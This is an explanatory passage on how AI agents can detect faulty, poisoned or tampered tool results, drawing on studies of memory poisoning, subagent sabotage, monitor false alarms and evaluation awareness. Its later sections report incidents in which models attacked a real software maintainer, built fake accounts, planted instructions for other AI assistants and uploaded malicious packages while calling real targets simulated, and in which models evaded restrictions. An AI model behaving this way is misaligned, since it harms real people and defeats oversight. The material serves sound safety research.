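An agent that suspects a tool is returning old results can write a random *k*-bit token to a file and read the file back. If the tool replays a result from before the agent chose the token, the result matches the token with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for *k* = 20. A match therefore practically rules out a simple replay.

An attacker between the agent and the storage can keep the token from a write, discard the write, and return the token when the agent asks for it. The token will then always match, however long it is, so a match doesn't show that the write was stored. To detect this, the agent needs a reading through a path the attacker doesn't control, such as a second machine with its own connection to the storage.

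Cryptography can protect a check that passes through the attacker's software. If the storage server and a trusted checker share a secret key, the checker can send a fresh random number, and the server can return a code computed from the key, that number and the file's contents. An intermediary without the key can't produce the code. If the code didn't depend on the contents, an attacker could relay the number and the code but drop everything else. The key and the comparison should stay out of the agent's transcript if the attacker might read or edit it.

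None of this helps if the attacker controls the program the agent calls. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes a compromised shopping tool. The agent places an order with the right details, but the tool sends the goods to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. The agent could discover this only by checking the delivery address with the shop through a separate channel.

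### Poisoned tools and poisoned memory

Most experiments on language-model agents use much cruder deceptions than these, yet the deceptions often work. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, built software that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. In one experiment, agents judged factual claims after retrieving ten passages. Of the verdicts they gave, 7.9 per cent were wrong without tampering, 40.2 per cent with one false passage among the ten, and 55.8 per cent with three. False passages in a neutral news style misled the agents more often than formal ones full of citations.

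In another experiment, agents followed references from paper to paper, and some references led into loops of invented papers. GPT-4o entered the loops in 94.6 per cent of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3 per cent. Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content gives almost no guarantee of resisting such traps, but their figures only weakly support this. They treat one of the five models as untested on the loops because it hardly used its tools. Of the other four, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in both experiments and Qwen2.5 did worst in both. All five models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

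False information can do more lasting damage when an agent keeps notes between sessions. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) attached a malicious instruction to a single tool result, then gave the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions. All five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees. In their example, an email misstates where the user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory might misdirect one invoice, but a memory system can store the claim as the user's preference and apply it to every later invoice. The agent may then have no record that the claim came from a stranger's email.

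Ordinary testing would miss this weakness. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents completed 91 to 97 per cent of tasks correctly with clean memory, but poisoned memory changed their answers to the attacker's target in 55 to 67 per cent of cases. Poisoned entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more harm than those from users. Developers can't simply have agents remember less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing and retrieving information freely improves performance on long tasks but also increases exposure to poisoning.

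### Sabotage by another agent

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestrators, which are agents that assign work to other agents and decide whose advice to follow. Each orchestrator had four subagents and could change files only through them. One subagent had a private instruction that made it risky, while the other three served the user. The results cover 27,826 runs on 16 combinations of model and harness.

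In one run, the user wanted to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool, but its script deleted every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job to the risky subagent. Another subagent checked the work only after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 48 to 100 per cent across systems. No contradicting evidence appeared in 73.2 per cent of tasks when orchestrators could choose how many subagents to consult, or in 48.8 per cent when they had to consult all four.

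Correcting course early made the risk much less likely to spread. It still spread in 13.4 per cent of tasks when the orchestrator changed course before the first action, compared with 56.5 per cent when it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1 per cent of cases.

Requiring an agent to check before acting did little to reduce harm when Mao and colleagues tested the rule directly on one model, Minimax-M3. The model's score for harm at the end of the task fell from 17.6 to 17.3 in one harness and rose by about a point in each of the other two. Orchestrators that correct themselves early may be better in other ways, or face easier cases. Checking also helps only if there is something to find, and in the harness where forced checking did worst overall, a safer response reached the orchestrator in only 20 per cent of tasks.

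Orchestrators also relied on labels showing which subagents belonged to their own model family. When the researchers reversed these labels, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response rose from 25.9 to 74.6 per cent. Certifying the labels as genuine increased final harm in all three harnesses, perhaps because a true label made a subagent look more trustworthy without making it safer.

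The subagent's motive made little difference to how often risk spread. Among tasks with an unsafe response, risk spread in 29.2 per cent when the subagent was pursuing an attack and in 26.2 per cent when it merely ignored the danger.

### Sabotage or a bug?

An agent that has found a mismatch can compare the two explanations using the odds form of Bayes' rule. With *S* for sabotage, *B* for a bug and *E* for the evidence,

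P(*S* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*) = [P(*E* | *S*) / P(*E* | *B*)] × [P(*S*) / P(*B*)].

Evidence can strongly favor sabotage over a bug only if a bug would rarely produce it. If one mismatch in a thousand is deliberate, the evidence has to be about a thousand times more likely under sabotage than under a bug before the two explanations are equally probable.

Broken centrifuges at Natanz were poor evidence of tampering. Up to ten per cent could fail in a normal year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. A pressure reading that repeated exactly every 21 seconds would have been much stronger evidence, since real noise doesn't repeat. Exact repetition is weaker evidence for a software agent, because caches often return exact copies of old results. Even if a program echoes back a token that the agent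 wrote and no file contains it, there may have been no tampering, since the program may have held the new data in memory and crashed before saving it.

Watermarks can sometimes separate the two explanations. Weerakkody and colleagues describe a test that compares the readings with a simulation driven by the same random signal. Replayed readings don't correlate with the simulation, but readings from a sensor that reads ten per cent too high still would. A dead sensor would also fail the test, so a missing watermark doesn't prove an attack.

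Changes that serve somebody's purpose are better evidence of tampering. A bug can easily lose a delivery address, but it will rarely substitute a stranger's working address and still show the original in the confirmation. Evidence about the software itself is better still, such as a log of who modified a tool or a difference between the installed copy and the published one. Stuxnet came to light this way, after an antivirus company found the program in 2010 and analysts worked out its purpose from the code.

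Containing the damage often doesn't require knowing its cause first. *PropGuard* (2026), a method for protecting groups of agents, has a model judge whether an agent is compromised and whether the problem came from messages, tools, memory or the agent itself. An agent that blindly follows corrupted tool output counts as compromised, whether an attacker or a bug corrupted the output. This rule is sensible for deciding what to stop trusting, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. An agent with two conflicting readings can report both, say where each came from, and leave the cause open.

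## Vigilance, false alarms and base rates

Training aims to make an agent vigilant, meaning able and ready to notice real mismatches while raising few false alarms. An agent that reported a problem after every command would never miss a mismatch, but its reports would be useless. Distinguishing vigilance from plain suspicion therefore requires counting both the mismatches an agent catches and how often it reports a problem when nothing is wrong.

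### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people make uncertain perceptual judgments, also applies to agents. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of faulty results that an agent reports as problems, and the false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of sound results that it reports. The theory assumes that each result gives the agent some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty results give more on average, but some sound results look odd and some faulty ones look fine. The agent therefore needs a decision threshold, the amount of evidence at which it reports a problem. Lowering the threshold raises both *H* and *F*.

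Sensitivity, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", measures how well the agent can tell faulty results from sound ones, wherever its threshold lies. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas for sensitivity and for the position of the threshold, *c*:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. An agent that reports problems at the same rate for faulty and sound results has a *d′* of 0. A negative *c* means the agent reports problems readily.

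The agents in Kraishan's experiment treated 58.8 per cent of plausible wrong values as problems, and 26.8 per cent of sound results. Since z(0.588) is 0.22 and z(0.268) is −0.62, their *d′* for these silent faults was 0.84. For loud faults, with a hit rate of 91.3 per cent, it was 1.98. These are rough figures that pool six models. Combining the ends of Kraishan's 95 per cent confidence intervals gives a *d′* for silent faults between about 0.2 and 1.5.

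Kraishan left out the clean runs in which the environment returned a genuine error. Including them would have raised the apparent false alarm rate to roughly 40 per cent.

An agent with a *d′* of 0.84 could catch 91.3 per cent of silent faults by lowering its threshold for reporting one, but it would then also report about 70 per cent of sound results as faults.

A single accuracy score hides this trade-off. On a benchmark for deciding when to call a tool, Dong and colleagues found nearly the same balanced accuracy for Gemma-2-9b (0.65) and Phi-3.5-mini (0.64). Yet Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

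Training can also move the threshold without improving sensitivity. Dong and colleagues made models readier to act by adding a pattern to their internal activations, then trained four models to imitate their own altered versions. This moved the threshold but did not significantly change sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the threshold. Their questions were about whether to act (for example, whether to use a humidifier in a wet room), not whether an action had worked. Even so, an agent that reports more problems after training may not have become better at recognising them. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) finds that changing a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, affects sensitivity as well as the threshold, so temperature can't be used to adjust the threshold alone.

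*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of suspicion. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The evidence of the violation was always visible, but each recommendation came with an account of how an assistant had supposedly checked it, and these accounts varied in detail. At every level of detail, the reviewers rejected at least 99 per cent of bad recommendations on average. But as the accounts became more detailed, one model's false alarm rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent. By then it rejected nearly everything, so its rejections carried almost no information. The effect was concentrated in the three open-weight models, and the two Claude models barely changed.

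Gemini 3.1 Pro did better in the ToolMaze tests after a warning about tool failures, but without clean runs for comparison, that gain could also be partly due to suspicion.

### When faults are rare

How far a user can trust an alarm also depends on the base rate, π, which is the share of results that are faulty to begin with. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are right is

π*H* / [π*H* + (1 − π)*F*].

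If 100 of 10,000 results were faulty, an agent with Kraishan's rates would report 59 of them, along with about 2,650 of the 9,900 sound results. The user would have to read about 45 false alarms for every correct one.

*Outcome Monitors* describes a much better detector, a program that learns rules from clean runs, such as that a price is always positive, and checks each tool result against them. It flagged 79.6 per cent of silent faults and 1.39 per cent of sound results. In the same 10,000 results it would raise about 80 true alarms and 138 false ones, so 37 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The table compares these figures with those for an earlier version and those for the same program on unfamiliar faults, where the false alarm rate is assumed to be the same.

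| Detector | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | Alarms that are right if 1 result in 100 is faulty | If 1 in 10 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan's agents, silent faults | 58.8% | 26.8% | 0.84 | 2% | 20% |
| Monitor, earlier version | 55.0% | 18.0% | 1.04 | 3% | 25% |
| Monitor, final version | 79.6% | 1.39% | 3.03 | 37% | 86% |
| Monitor, unfamiliar faults | 45.7% | 1.39% | 2.09 | 25% | 79% |

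The agents in the top row need to become more sensitive, or get help from something more sensitive, because a stricter threshold would not be enough. With a *d′* of 0.84, an agent that cut its false alarms to 1 per cent would catch only about 7 per cent of silent faults, and still only about 6 per cent of its alarms would be right.

The rate of one faulty result in 100 is illustrative, but some evidence suggests it is realistic. The monitor flagged 0.80 per cent of recorded responses that 427 public tools had marked as successful. If every alarm was right and the monitor catches about half of real faults, at most 1.6 per cent of those responses were faulty. The true figure could be higher, because the monitor had learned its rules from the same tools and would not have flagged a fault that was always present.

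Even at a low rate, false alarms add up over a long task. In a separate test, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 114 clean runs. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 1.39 per cent per result gives an even chance of at least one false alarm in a run with 50 results.

The same arithmetic applies when a monitor judges whole runs instead of single results. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a detector that compares a model's internal activations with those from successful runs. With the false alarm rate set at 10 per cent, a quarter of its alarms would be correct if 5 per cent of runs fail, but only 6 per cent of its alarms would be correct if 1 per cent of runs fail. They recommend using the detector to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace human review.

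### Rewards and the training mix

In reinforcement learning, the rewards determine when it pays an agent to report a problem. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained VeriGUI, an agent that operates phone apps, to state after each action whether the action had succeeded or left the screen unchanged. A correct verdict earned +1. Claiming success after a failure cost 2 points, and claiming failure after a success cost 0.5. (Zhang and colleagues call the cheaper error a "miss" because they treat success as the positive verdict. In the terms used here it is a false alarm.)

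Let *p* be the probability that the action failed, given everything the agent can see. Its expected reward is

- for reporting failure: *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 0.5
- for reporting success: (1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 1 − 3*p*.

The two are equal when 4.5*p* = 1.5, so the agent should report failure whenever *p* is above one third. If both errors were penalized equally, the threshold would be one half. VeriGUI's threshold is lower because it penalizes a false claim of success more than a false report of failure.

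An agent that ignores the screen can still earn reward by always giving the same verdict. How much it earns depends on the share of failures in the training data:

| Share of failures | Always reporting failure | Always reporting success | Extra reward for perfect verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.425 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.75 |

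The last column is the gap between the reward for a perfect judge, which is always 1, and the reward for the better of the two fixed verdicts. If half the cases are failures, always reporting failure earns a positive reward. If only 5 per cent are, always reporting failure loses reward, but always reporting success earns 0.85, so checking the screen gains little. The incentive to check is greatest when one third of cases are failures. The share in VeriGUI's training data was close to this, at 30 per cent.

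Zhang and colleagues compared several proportions of failures in the training data, though only in an earlier stage of training where the model imitated examples and received no rewards. The agent chose the right recovery action in 29.7 per cent of test cases with no failures in the data, 30.3 per cent with 10 per cent failures, and 45.5 per cent with 30 per cent failures. Raising the proportion to 50 per cent brought no further gain and lowered accuracy on ordinary steps from 41.7 to 39.2 per cent. Both robustness measures cover only failed actions, so the results don't show how often the agent doubted actions that had worked.

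A training mix with many failures can help an agent learn but leave it too suspicious in real use. Suppose a screen is *r* times as likely to appear after a failure as after a success. Seeing that screen multiplies the odds of failure by *r*. When 30 per cent of actions fail, weak evidence with an *r* of 1.17 is enough to raise the probability of failure to one third. When 1 per cent fail, *r* has to be 49.5. An agent that kept its training habits in this second setting would report failure on some screens where the true probability was only 1.2 per cent. An unchanged screen is usually much stronger evidence than this, so the problem mainly concerns ambiguous results. One solution is to train on many failures, then use a realistic mix of cases to raise the threshold for reporting failure. Experiments by Dong and colleagues suggest this is possible without losing sensitivity.

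VeriGUI's training algorithm also weakens the penalty for false claims of success. For each screen, the model writes six answers. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If three answers give the right verdict, three give the wrong one, and all six are otherwise equally good, the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones get −1, whether a wrong verdict lowers the reward by 2 points or 0.5. The extra penalty then has no effect, and the threshold returns to one half. In practice, the answers also earn rewards for choosing the right next action, so some of the penalty remains. The trained agent's threshold may therefore differ from the one-third implied by the rewards as written.

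### Testing for vigilance

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, points out that scoring only hits rewards suspicion. It addresses this by placing true but surprising statements among the errors. A test for agents could likewise include sound results that look odd, such as a search that correctly returns nothing.

A test for false alarms also needs many clean cases, in which nothing has gone wrong. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave two Claude models maths problems and tools that sometimes returned wrong answers. When the models had to check their work before submitting it, each wrongly distrusted a tool in 1 of 31 clean runs, or 3.2 per cent. With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends to about 17 per cent. If 1 per cent of results were faulty and the models caught every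 fault, 24 per cent of their alarms would be correct at a false-alarm rate of 3.2 per cent, but only 6 per cent would be correct at a rate of 17 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs about 300 clean cases with no false alarms.

Researchers also have to repeat clean runs, because agents vary so much from one run to the next. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking, two clean runs of a task ended in the same state 84.4 per cent of the time, but for three of Kraishan's other models the figure was 41.7 per cent. Kraishan notes that treating a single clean run as the standard would have made three of the four faults look harmful even though they had no clear effect on the end state.

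An agent may also pass a test by exploiting a pattern in the faults. In *When Tools Lie*, 213 of the 221 wrong results came from the agent's first tool call, so an agent that doubted only its first result would have caught nearly all of them. VeriGUI's simulated failures always left the screen unchanged, so a program that compared two screenshots could have caught them all. Testers can guard against this by varying the position and type of the faults and by running simple rules like these as baselines.

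Naagarajan and Streif tested methods for identifying the step at which an agent went wrong, using simulated customer service runs that failed without raising an error. In three sets of runs, a rule that always chose the last step, without reading anything, was right for 67 to 96 per cent of failures. None of the methods they tested on those sets beat it, including GPT-4o as a judge.

The last-step rule succeeded because of how the failures were labeled. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each run on a fresh copy of the database, looking for the first change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. In one large set, only 66 of 596 failures had such a change. In most of the others the agent had given up, so the label marked the point where it did, which is nearly always at the end. On failures where replay could confirm such a change, the rule did little better than chance.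 Several published methods clearly beat simple rules on other benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that locating errors is hopeless. It is a reason to report a method's margin over the best simple rule.

Developers should also test detectors on faults they didn't design them for. The monitor's hit rate fell from 79.6 per cent to about 46 per cent on faults written by someone who drew on real incidents and hadn't seen the monitor's rules. In one set of these faults, it caught 83 per cent of those that affected structured values, such as a number with the wrong type, but only 22 per cent of errors inside plausible text.

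Noticing a problem, changing the plan, recovering and reporting need separate scores. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) finds that agents sometimes question a result in their reasoning and then give it to the user without a warning. A test that scored only the final answer would count that as a failure to notice. Agents can also raise an alarm for the wrong reason, so Chen and colleagues checked whether each correct rejection named the requirement that the recommendation had broken, and found that 98 per cent did.

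To score recovery, a tester has to inspect the environment itself, because a failed run can end with as polite a message as a successful one. A correct end state isn't enough either. The monitor's developers tracked false values from the incident-based faults and found that about one in five had spread to a later tool call or the final answer, yet nearly two thirds of the runs where this happened still passed.

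If a language model does the scoring, its errors can distort the result. Kraishan's model judge and a human coder gave different scores in about 14 per cent of trials. If the judge had erred that often in both directions, the measured rates of 58.8 and 26.8 per cent would correspond to true rates of about 62 and 18 per cent, and *d′* would be about 1.2 instead of 0.84. The error rate can't have been 14 per cent in both directions throughout, because the measured rate could then never exceed 86 per cent, and it was 91.3 per cent for loud faults. A tester should therefore compare the judge's scores with people's separately for clean runs, silent faults and loud faults.

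Overall accuracy is a poor way to validate a judge. In one of Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a Mistral model flagged 640 of 660 runs as failures, including all 64 that had succeeded. It was right 87 per cent of the time, but only because 90 per cent of the runs had failed. When they asked it for a yes-or-no verdict instead, it called 99 per cent of runs failures.

### The cost of checking everything

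Requiring a check can work very well. In *When Tools Lie*, wrong tool results lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 100 to 72.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5's from 100 to 81.5 per cent. A mandatory check before submission brought both back to 100 per cent. With optional checking tools, accuracy was only between 79 and 85 per cent, and the models called those tools in just 26 of 109 runs with a wrong result. But the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and each wrong result occurred only once. In 11 of the 55 runs with a mandatory check, the agent got the right value simply by repeating the call.

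Checks take time and money. VeriGUI's smaller version wrote about 45 per cent more text per step than the model it was built on, and its runs took about 26 per cent longer. Total output per run rose by only 6 per cent, probably because the agent spent less time repeating failed actions. Checks by a second model can cost far more. In one comparison, a rule-based monitor added 7 per cent to the cost of a run and raised task completion by 15 percentage points, while a reviewer model added 498 per cent and raised completion by about 4 points.

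These gains come from runs that all contained a fault. In ordinary use, most of the monitor's overhead comes from runs without a fault, where a false alarm can also derail a task that was going well. On clean tasks, the monitor's average effect on completion was zero, but the confidence interval extended to a loss of 5.26 points. On faulty tasks, the lower bound of the gain was 11.25 points. At both of these pessimistic bounds, the monitor would help overall only if at least 32 per cent of tasks contained a fault (5.26 / (5.26 + 11.25) = 0.32).

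Leaving false alarms aside, a single check is worth making if π*H* times the damage that an undetected fault would cause outweighs the time and compute the check takes. If 1 result in 100 is faulty and a check catches 80 per cent of faults, it takes an average of 125 checks to catch one. That is a lot of checking for a search query the agent can easily repeat, but little compared with the damage a mistaken deletion or payment could do. In the Gemini CLI incident, listing the destination folder before moving the files would have taken one command.

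## Taking a mismatch as a sign of a test

Developers deliberately put many faults into agents' training and testing environments, so an agent that finds a mismatch may conclude that its surroundings are artificial and that nothing it does there matters. Sometimes the surroundings are artificial, but in 2026 models also described real people and websites as simulated while attacking them. Developers at first thought this belief caused the attacks, but later evidence makes that doubtful.

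### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used normally. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) analyses both a model's ability to tell the two apart and its tendency to do so, which can differ a lot. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. While working, the model considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2 per cent of runs. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 per cent of the time.

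Simulation awareness is the related belief that the environment is artificial. An agent in a cybersecurity exercise may correctly think that the network is simulated without suspecting that anyone is studying its conduct. This belief may make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real use, because it thinks nobody can get hurt, whereas the belief that someone is judging its conduct may make it behave better.

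Inconsistent tool results encourage simulation awareness because simulated tools do produce them. In the AISI tests, a language model wrote the results of the agent's commands. Such a simulator can write a convincing web page, but it can't easily invent a digital signature that passes a mathematical check. In one run, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that if a website's security certificate failed a real cryptographic check, the tool had probably made up its other results too.

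In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 per cent for the other six models. These statements were correct, so they can't count as excessive suspicion, which can only be measured in cases where the results are genuine. Järviniemi and colleagues cite one such measurement from OpenAI, which found simulation awareness in 0.76 per cent of its internal deployment traffic.

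### Choosing between explanations

Suppose an agent changes a server setting, the tool reports success, and a second command shows the old value. The agent could explain this in at least four ways, each of which predicts something else it could look for:

| Explanation | What the agent might also find |
|---|---|
| Its own mistake | The new value is in another file or on another server |
| A bug | The same write fails again, or other users have reported it |
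| Tampering | A separate connection to the server shows a different value |
| A simulation | Results contradict one another in ways that no single program would produce |

An agent can easily misuse the explanation that it is in a simulation, because a simulator could produce any result. An explanation that fits every result equally well gains no support from any of them. Being in a simulation also doesn't rule out other explanations for a mismatch, since simulated servers have bugs and agents make mistakes in simulations. An agent that suspects a simulation still has reason to check whether it edited the wrong file.

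Probability theory also limits what can count as evidence. If *S* is the hypothesis of a simulation and *E* is a piece of evidence,

P(*S*) = P(*E*) × P(*S* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*S* | not *E*).

The probability of a simulation before checking the dates is an average of the probabilities after finding them consistent and after finding them contradictory. If contradictory dates would make a simulation more likely, then consistent dates must make it less likely. In about 1 per cent of its answers about whether a target was real, Mythos 5 broke this rule by treating agreement between independent sources about the date as a sign of a high-quality simulation.

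### Acting as if nothing is real

An agent should stay careful even when it has good reason to suspect that it is being tested. The table lists illustrative downsides for an agent that could finish its task by interfering with someone else's server. Here, being careful means leaving the server alone and reporting the problem.

| | Surroundings are real | Surroundings are simulated |
|---|---|---|
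| Be careful | 1 | 1 |
| Act as if nothing is real | 1,000 | 0 |

If *q* is the probability of a simulation, carelessness has an expected loss of 1,000 × (1 − *q*), compared with a loss of 1 from being careful. Carelessness is therefore better only if *q* is above 99.9 per cent. An agent that is careless because it is 95 per cent sure accepts an expected loss of 50 to avoid a loss of 1. More generally, if *c* is the loss from being careful and *L* is the loss from a real mistake, carelessness is better only when *q* exceeds 1 − *c*/*L*. For a step that is easy to undo, with *L* at 2 and *c* still at 1, the threshold falls to 50 per cent.

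The zero in the table is also too favorable, because developers use test results to decide what an agent may do in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

### The AISI incident

In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden text. The testers deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

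In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious code change to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and planted instructions for other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

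The agent also repeated that description in a summary of its transcript. When a transcript grows too long, many harnesses have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. The summary in this run called real people personas and a real webmail account a simulation, so an earlier guess now looked like an established fact.

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the run from a point just before the model submitted its malicious change. They replaced the misleading labels with neutral words, then added as many as 16 clarifications to the summary. These stated, among other things, that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people. A simulator answered the agent's commands, so the replays could not harm anyone.

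They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every replay, meaning that it completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action. When the summary also had a section telling it not to attack the maintainer and to undo what it had already done, it continued in 3 of 25. The direct instruction therefore had far more effect than the facts about the target, but continuing in three replays despite that instruction is still a serious failure.

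The clarifications changed what the model said but not how often it attacked. In separate copies of the same situation, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the attack instead of letting it continue. With about four clarifications, it began to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

### Ordinary facts as signs of staging

Mythos 5 gave many bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models made when asked whether the maintainer was real, and counted how often each appeared. The most common, in 90 per cent of Mythos 5's answers, was that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained *CLAUDE.md*, a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. But human programmers who use the assistant also have this file, so it is weak evidence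 that the maintainer is an AI.

In 83 per cent of answers, the model cited the maintainer's public mention of AI coding tools, and in 21 per cent it noted that the project resembled the theme of the exercise. It had found the project by searching for words related to that theme, so the resemblance was inevitable.

Mythos 5 also treated the year 2026 on clocks or certificates as a sign that the environment was artificial. It did so in 12 per cent of its answers, even though Anthropic had released it in June 2026. A plausible explanation is that most of a model's training text comes from earlier years, so the present looks like the future. But developers always finish collecting training text before they release a model, so a model should expect to see later dates in real use, and such dates are not evidence of a simulation.

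Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce, as random examples, two of AISI's own simulated exercises, which were set in June and November 2025. For a model released in 2026, a 2025 date would have been better grounds for suspecting a test than the correct year.

None of the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Carelessness alone should produce errors in both directions, so this pattern suggests a bias towards conclusions that let the model continue its task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". When they told models to investigate the maintainer before answering, Mythos 5 concluded in every run that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models often concluded that the maintainer was real. This comparison is weaker evidence because the investigation took place in a simulation.

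### Whether the belief caused the attacks

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, evidence that the maintainer was real should have reduced the attacks. That evidence changed the model's answers but didn't change how it acted. This doesn't prove that the belief had no effect, because the answers may not reflect what guides the model during a long task. But it does make it hard to defend the simple explanation that the model was harmlessly mistaken about where it was.

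The order of events also suggests that Mythos 5's stated belief that the maintainer was simulated was at least partly a consequence of the attack. In the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 said that the maintainer was simulated. Another model judged that the new tool results counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of these runs, were neutral in six, and supported a link in only one.

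Models also often attacked without any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Such reasoning appeared in 11 to 57 per cent of the replays in which they attacked, depending on the model.

Anthropic revised its own view of a related set of incidents. In July it had reported that Claude models attacked real systems during exercises because they apparently believed the systems were part of a simulation. The exercise instructions had said that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The three models it studied in depth behaved quite differently:

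- *Claude Mythos 5* uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public store of Python software, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Making the evidence of reality clearer did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points it noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or not.
- *An internal research model* spent considerable time testing the internet and decided that it was on a replica of the whole thing. It later realised its mistake and stopped at once. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, however, it usually continued the attack.
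- *Claude Opus 4.7* recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Opus 4.7 shows that a model can attack without believing its target is simulated, because it wrongly believed it had permission. In a similar confusion over names, OpenAI's models broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

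Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual tool results from the PyPI incident, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to see the results as evidence of a real system. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but did so less often when it had a task to finish.

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are milder and mostly look like persistence, with Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic groups them by what Claude did, not by what it believed. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies,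 and Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal. An agent that treats restrictions as problems to solve can behave this way even if it doesn't think the website is fake.

### Suspicion and conduct across models

To see how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises. Each exercise named an authorised target and began with a summary of many failed attempts to break into it. For five of the models, the table shows how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and how often they stated that their tool results were fabricated.

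| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The most suspicious model was not the most aggressive one, so differences in suspicion can't explain much of the difference between models. GPT-5.5 mainly gave practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping, so its zero isn't reassuring.

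The belief that an environment is a test may matter more for some newer models. In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI incident, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show whether they would have acted the same way in a real environment.

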